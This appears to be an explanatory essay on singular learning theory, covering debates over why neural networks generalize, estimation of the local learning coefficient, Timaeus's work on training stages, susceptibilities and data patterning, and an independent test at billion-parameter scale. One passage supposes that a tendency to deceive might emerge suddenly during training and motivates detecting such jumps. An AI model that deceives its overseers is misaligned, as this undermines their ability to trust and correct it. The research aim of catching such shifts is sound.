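Hoogland called the polynomial pathological because its symmetries are the same at every setting of the weights, while a neural network's symmetries vary with the weights. His example was a ReLU network whose function is a line with several bends. If training straightens one bend, the position of that neuron's bend can move along the straight section without changing the function, so the simpler function has an extra direction in which the weights can vary freely. He expects this to hold widely, and thinks what matters is λ relative to the highest value in the same model class. Skalse agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but the two disagreed about whether SLT had established this or merely assumed it.

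### A bias in the map from weights to functions

Skalse prefers a different explanation. If a network's weights are random, the probability that it computes a particular function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, so a function that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times less likely. Training is roughly similar to drawing at random from the weights that fit the data, so it will usually find a simple function that fits. Skalse thinks this makes the machinery of SLT unnecessary.

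One commenter replied that this leaves the same gap. Any map that is easy to describe must give very complicated functions a low probability, because a function with a large share of weight space can be described briefly by specifying the map and then the region. This holds for polynomial fitting too, which often generalizes badly. Neural networks must differ by also giving a high probability to most of the simple functions that people care about, and Skalse had not explained why they do. The commenter saw λ as a tool for measuring how much of weight space each function occupies.

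Another commenter sketched how SLT might fill the gap. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and the learner has four. The learner can then vary some weights without changing its output. The spare neuron can copy another neuron and share its output in any proportion, or it can switch off, leaving its incoming weights free to take any value. This freedom lowers λ. If four neurons had generated the data, the learner would not have it. Skalse asked whether the commenter was assuming that the bias of neural networks matches the world. The commenter answered that he was assuming only that small networks describe the world well. That is close to the assumption of compositional structure on which useful approximation results depend, and it can at least be tested.

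### Murfet's reply

Murfet separated two puzzles that people conflate. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can generalize at all, given formulas such as the Bayesian Information Criterion that penalise every weight. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to resolving this, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit, the link between Bayesian learning and actual training, and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people actually give them. Murfet conceded that SLT is far from explaining this. Its results specific to neural networks covered only simple cases, such as shallow networks and deep linear ones, and nobody could define what makes a dataset "natural".

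Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, put better than in the original post. He added that how large models can generalize had never seemed very mysterious to him, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and so is as overparameterized as a learner can be. That is true, but theorists who judged networks by their number of weights did expect large ones to fail, and λ shows precisely where that method goes wrong.

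Murfet still thought SLT had narrowed the harder puzzle to the question of why networks on natural data have a low loss, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation. Skalse granted that this reduction was not trivial. It turns an open-ended question into one about measurable quantities, though answering it might require studying the map, as Skalse recommends.

Murfet called the criticism of how LessWrong posts presented SLT fair, and had met people, including some at a meeting in Berkeley, who believed that the theory had solved the harder puzzle. Murfet found the title of Hoogland's explainer "clickbaity" but the text more careful. Murfet now saw the value of SLT mainly in understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training.

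### Sample size and gradient descent

The formula F ≈ nL + λ log n leaves out a constant, which can be ignored only if n is large enough. Suppose that in the earlier example the prior gives region A e^1000 times as much volume as region B. The posterior then favors B only after about 154,000 samples, three times as many as before. Such a ratio is plausible in a large network, since a 10% wider range for each of 10,500 weights is enough to produce it.

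Whether SLT explains generalization became the central dispute in a spring 2026 exchange in the comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A reader asked whether SLT hadn't already explained why overparameterized networks generalize, and Murfet answered that it had not. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, added that the theory covers a special case of Bayesian learning and does not show why the priors of neural networks are good.

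A third commenter, who is working on a rival proof with the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, argued that letting the data grow without limit while the network stays fixed is the opposite of overparameterization, and that generalization is about guessing correctly from little data. The commenter guessed that Bayesian networks already favour simpler functions at sample sizes where the terms SLT drops are still larger than those it keeps. They had little confidence in this guess for most cases, but strong confidence for extremely wide networks.

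Murfet objected to describing SLT as a theory of the infinite limit. Much of its mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the expected loss, and physicists routinely use such expansions beyond the range where they have been proved valid. Murfet held that only experiments can decide where the expansions work. In 2023 Murfet had reported that the free energy formula did surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model, but said its usefulness for large models was an open question. The commenter replied that theorists could also estimate the dropped terms directly, and invited Murfet to register opposite guesses.

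Hoogland considered this doubt in January 2023 and listed it among the objections he did not think were good. He joked that a few trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models train on, are much closer to infinity than to zero. But the dropped terms can grow with the number of weights, so a large n alone doesn't guarantee that they are negligible.

Vaintrob's essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues against the leading terms in more detail, on the grounds that singularities are fragile. For example, a loss of w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² is almost flat along w₂. With far fewer than a million samples, the learner behaves as if λ were 1/2. With far more, the slight curvature matters and λ becomes 1. Vaintrob expects such small imperfections to remove most singularities from real networks in the limit of infinite data, apart from those built into the architecture.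 Hoogland had listed a related problem as a real objection: no setting of the weights reproduces a real data distribution exactly.

Vaintrob gives two examples. The first is networks that learn addition on a clock face. A mean-field calculation, which experiments confirm, shows that every neuron contributes separately to the free energy, so no single singularity determines it. The coefficient is also irrational, whereas λ must be rational. The second is a linear network that learns to factor a matrix. SLT makes a clean prediction only if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks they tend to fall off gradually, and Vaintrob calculates that the singular approximation then gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. These are serious counterexamples, although the matrix case is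 a simplified model of training. In 2023 Vaintrob had thought realistic samples were large enough for approximate singularities to show up in measurements.

The remaining doubt is that engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not by sampling from a posterior. SGD adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. In January 2023 Hoogland called this gap his biggest source of doubt. Skalse, otherwise the harsher critic, thinks it matters little because experiments have found the two processes to be similar. Vaintrob disagreed because networks that could learn the general rule for clock addition sometimes memorize the examples instead. Skalse replied that the posterior also gives memorization some probability, so the test is whether it happens more often than the posterior predicts. In 2026 Murfet expected the posterior probabilities of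 different regions to govern much of SGD's behavior, but said this had yet to be shown.

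## Developmental interpretability and the test of prediction

Hoogland's critics wanted SLT to predict something about real networks that nobody had yet measured. In October 2023 he and his collaborators announced Timaeus, whose research agenda came largely from Murfet. Timaeus started with four people and $145,000, and by early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year.

Its first programme was developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure through the stages in which it forms during training. The name alludes to developmental biology, which explains an organism partly by how it grew from an embryo. The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will jump between regions of weights, and the founders conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen during training are jumps of this kind. They also expected many of a network's circuits,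 the groups of components that together carry out a computation, to form in these jumps.

If the founders were right, the jumps would matter for safety. Between jumps, a network would change slowly enough for people to extrapolate its behavior, but a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive might appear suddenly during one. A developer who could detect the jumps would know when to inspect the network, and might stop the training run or change the training data. The founders admitted that nobody knew how common the jumps were, or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

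### Estimating the local learning coefficient

To detect changes that the loss curve might hide, Timaeus uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), the learning coefficient λ of the region around one setting of the weights, w*. Watanabe's λ describes the best weights overall, which training rarely finds. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the local version needs only a local minimum. Nobody can measure the volume of such a region directly in millions of dimensions, so Edmund Lau, Murfet and colleagues devised a way to estimate λ by sampling:

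1. Record the loss Lₙ(w*) of the trained network.
2. Let the weights wander. At each step, move them downhill on a small batch of data, pull them back towards w*, and add random noise.
3. Average the loss over many of these steps.
4. Subtract the original loss and multiply by nβ.

estimated λ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)]

The sampling procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), should visit each setting w with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). Here n is the number of examples, β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler favors a low loss, and γ is the strength of the pull toward w*.

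Without the pull, the result follows from the definition of λ. The volume of weights whose loss is within t of the minimum grows as t^λ, so the sampler lands on weights with excess loss t with probability proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt). The average of t is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. Each bowl-shaped direction adds 1/2 to λ regardless of its steepness, while flat directions add nothing.

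With the pull, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). If nβ is 1,000 and h is 0.01, the contribution is 0.45 when γ is 1, but only 0.05 when γ is 100. A network with many shallow directions can therefore get very different estimates under different settings. The estimate can also be negative if w* is not at a minimum, because the sampler then moves to nearby points with lower loss.

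Mathematicians know the exact λ for a few families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists several, including deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only linear functions. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and its estimates agreed well with the exact values. Theory had fixed these values in advance, so this was a real test of the sampler, but it did not test SLT's account of how networks learn.

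For other networks, *Exact Algebraic Computation* warns that nothing guarantees the sampler will converge. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Murfet and his co-authors expect the estimator to have a bias that depends on the step size.

### Stages in small transformers

The estimator became well known through experiments from 2024. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues trained a language model with 3 million weights for 50,000 steps. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier words. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever its curve levelled off.

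They found five stages, and some of the boundaries between them were not visible in the loss. The model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" has already appeared, the circuit predicts "cat" when "the" appears again. One attention head tracks which word preceded each word, and another copies the word that followed last time.

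SLT gave Hoogland and colleagues a reason to look for stages and a measuring tool for finding them, but it did not predict how many there would be, when they would come or what the model would learn in each. They worked that out afterwards with other tests.

The same is true of the refined LLC, which George Wang, Hoogland and others introduced later in 2024. They let only one attention head's weights vary, or measured the loss only on one kind of text, such as computer code. The heads' LLC curves separated as the heads took on different roles. This helped the researchers find a previously unknown "multigram" circuit, which predicts words from common combinations of earlier words, including some with gaps.

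An experiment from early 2025 relied more on the theory. Transformers learned to solve regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. They memorised the set when it was small and learned a general method when it was large. At sizes in between, they learned the general method first and then switched to memorisation. Timaeus explains this by the trade-off in the free energy formula, because memorisation fits better but its LLC rises with the number of tasks. The explanation is good, but people had already observed the reversal it accounts for.

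### Compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derived a relation before testing it. Engineers compress a network by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels. If the levels are a distance h apart, rounding confines the d weights to a cell of volume about h^d. Roughly, the loss rises by less than ε if this cell is no larger than the region where the loss stays within ε, which has a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives the number of bits that each weight needs:

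bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

They tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number was linearly related to the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98.

The theory predicted the direction of this relation, but the agreement is weaker than the R² suggests. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits. Both quantities also rise during training, so they would correlate with many other quantities that rise. The researchers describe the relation in one place as linear in bits and in another as linear in the number of levels, which grows exponentially with bits. The formula predicts only a relation that is linear in bits.

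The size of the effect is also a problem. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. This is at most half a bit, because λ is at most d/2, whereas representing a weight with only two levels takes a whole bit. The terms the formula omits must therefore supply most of the bits, and the theory does not predict how they change during training. Urdshals and colleagues present the result mainly as a check on the estimator, since nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and they acknowledge that their estimates probably differ from it.

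### How data shape a network

Timaeus has since moved from measuring how complex a network is to asking which data made it so. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, named after the quantity that tells physicists how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. A susceptibility describes how one component of a network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a particular word in a particular context. Researchers can calculate it without retraining, from the same kind of samples that they use for the LLC:

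χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here φ is the rise in loss from varying that component alone, ℓ is the loss on the chosen word and L is the average loss. In the 3-million-weight model, one pattern in these numbers linked repeated phrases in the data to the heads of the induction circuit. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a Pythia model with 14 million weights and found 510 interpretable clusters of words in context. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool.

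Bayesian influence functions replace φ with the loss on one example, to estimate how training on another example affects performance on it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, tested the estimates by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. Their method roughly matched EK-FAC, the best existing method, but did worse on the 14-million-weight Pythia model. They also ran it on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, where it linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle". In a speed test with few queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models.

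These predictions came before the retraining, but SLT deserves only part of the credit. The covariance formula is a standard result of statistical physics and holds whether or not a model is singular. SLT explains why the older method, which requires inverting a matrix of curvatures, fails for neural networks.

Hoogland also co-wrote two related papers in 2025. *The Loss Kernel* uses the same covariances to measure how similarly a trained network treats two inputs. The kernel separated the tasks in a synthetic problem, as theory predicted, and on photographs it roughly reproduced a dictionary's hierarchy of categories. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicted that one example's influence on another could change sign during training and peak between stages. The researchers confirmed this in a toy model and saw similar shifts in language models. The prediction describes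 a pattern but does not specify when the shifts will occur in a large model.

### Steering what a network learns

If susceptibilities describe how a network responds to a change in its data, researchers can invert the calculation to choose data that produce a desired network. Wang and Murfet (2026) call this the dual of interpretability in *Patterning*. If dμ = χ·dh gives the internal change dμ caused by a small change dh in the data, then dh = χ†·dμ gives the smallest data change whose effect is as close as possible to a chosen dμ, where χ† is a generalised inverse of the matrix χ.

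They first tried to control the induction circuit. They used susceptibilities to identify the words involved in repeated phrases, then trained new models with those words given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, with four models for each weighting. As they had predicted, giving the words no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and extra weight made the heads form sooner. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head, while those with fourfold weighting often had three. The result shows that susceptibilities pick out the relevant data. But anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that a model needs repeated phrases to learn it.

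In a second, more demanding test of the theory, small transformers had to judge whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. Wang and Murfet left strings such as "))((" out of the training data, because they have equal numbers of each parenthesis but are wrongly ordered. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

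When two solutions fit equally well, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, added more of each kind, and trained 100 new models on each data set. On the original data, the models averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, and most of them used the counting solution.

- Strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end were meant to favor counting. They raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as intended, and all 100 models learned to count. Average accuracy fell to 0.4%.
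- Strings with nearly equal numbers of each parenthesis, but with many closing ones too early, were meant to favor nesting by raising the LLC of counting. The LLC fell for both solutions instead, and fell more for nesting. Average accuracy still rose to 50%.

This is the clearest case in which SLT guided a successful prediction about what networks would learn. Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of both shifts, but were wrong about how one of them would happen. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes. The choice of strings also makes sense without SLT, because counting easily catches two extra parentheses at the end, while premature closing is a strong clue for a model that checks nesting. However, the researchers found these types of strings through their measurements.

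Later work has applied the approach elsewhere. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) concerns models of percolation, the study of when randomly placed open sites connect across a grid. It used susceptibilities to identify data that might make percolation easier to learn. Retraining with more of those data sped up learning, and retraining with less slowed it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used susceptibilities to try to remove biases from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

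### An outside test of the measurements

Most of this evidence comes from Timaeus and its collaborators. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports an independent test from the University of California, Los Angeles. Ji, Wang and Sun studied how a Pythia model with a billion weights closes nested brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components without using SLT, by switching off parts of the model and seeing which removals hurt performance. Removing the information about open brackets from the relevant components cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing the same amount of random information made little difference.

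They then compared each component's importance with how tightly the data constrained its weights. In the fully trained model, ranking components by LLC estimate gave similar results to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51, but much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. The number of constrained directions, the quantity closest to λ, barely tracked the circuit's components (0.09).

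Their results also cast doubt on what the standard estimator measures. Under the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the trained solution. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to weights that preserved the predictions. Ordinary curvature then accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the leading correction was about 0.03% of it, although SLT's claimed advantage over older theory lies in what curvature misses.

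The estimate did not settle on a value either. Raising the inverse temperature a hundredfold increased the number of constrained directions about sixteenfold, because the curvatures fell off gradually, with no gap between constrained and free directions. A similar fall-off led Vaintrob to doubt that clean singularities govern real networks.

The test covers one model and one artificial task. The standard sampler also tracked the model's growing ability to locate the last unclosed bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures did. The earlier findings about stages may therefore reflect something real about training, even if the quantity they measured is not λ.

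### Verified predictions and alignment

In its review of 2024, Timaeus claimed to have verified key predictions of SLT: networks learn in stages, the stages correspond to structures in the data, and changes in local geometry reveal them. The experiments support all three statements. But researchers had already observed in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly. The statements are also much less specific than the prediction that engineers confirmed with μP, and so general that a failed experiment would not count heavily against SLT.

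The term "phase transition" is also ambiguous. In SLT it means a jump of the posterior, but researchers often use it for any sudden drop in the loss during training. Such a drop can also happen without a competing solution, when several parts of a network become useful only together. One of the theory's proponents conceded in 2023 that nobody had established Bayesian phase transitions outside toy models, though it was reasonable to expect them. A levelling-off in the LLC does not establish that a Bayesian phase transition has occurred. An earlier title of Hoogland and colleagues' paper on stages said that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but the title of the 2025 journal version has "and" in place of "drives", so it no longer makes a causal claim.

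Hoogland still thinks safety needs theory, and in a 2025 talk he argued for this by analogy with the steam engine. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and boilers often exploded. The analogy only partly supports him, because better steel, regular inspections and manufacturing standards did much to stop the explosions. SLT might be more useful for inspecting models than as a complete theory.

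The recent work also suits alignment better than the original search for transitions did, because developers already shape a model's behavior largely by choosing its training data. But progress has been slower than planned. In early 2025 Timaeus intended to reach models with tens of billions of weights that year, and to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in leading models within six to twelve months. The largest models in Ji and colleagues' November 2026 survey of the field are the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia and a reward model with 9 billion weights. Wang and Murfet say that researchers still need to establish how the internal quantities they can steer relate to safe behavior.
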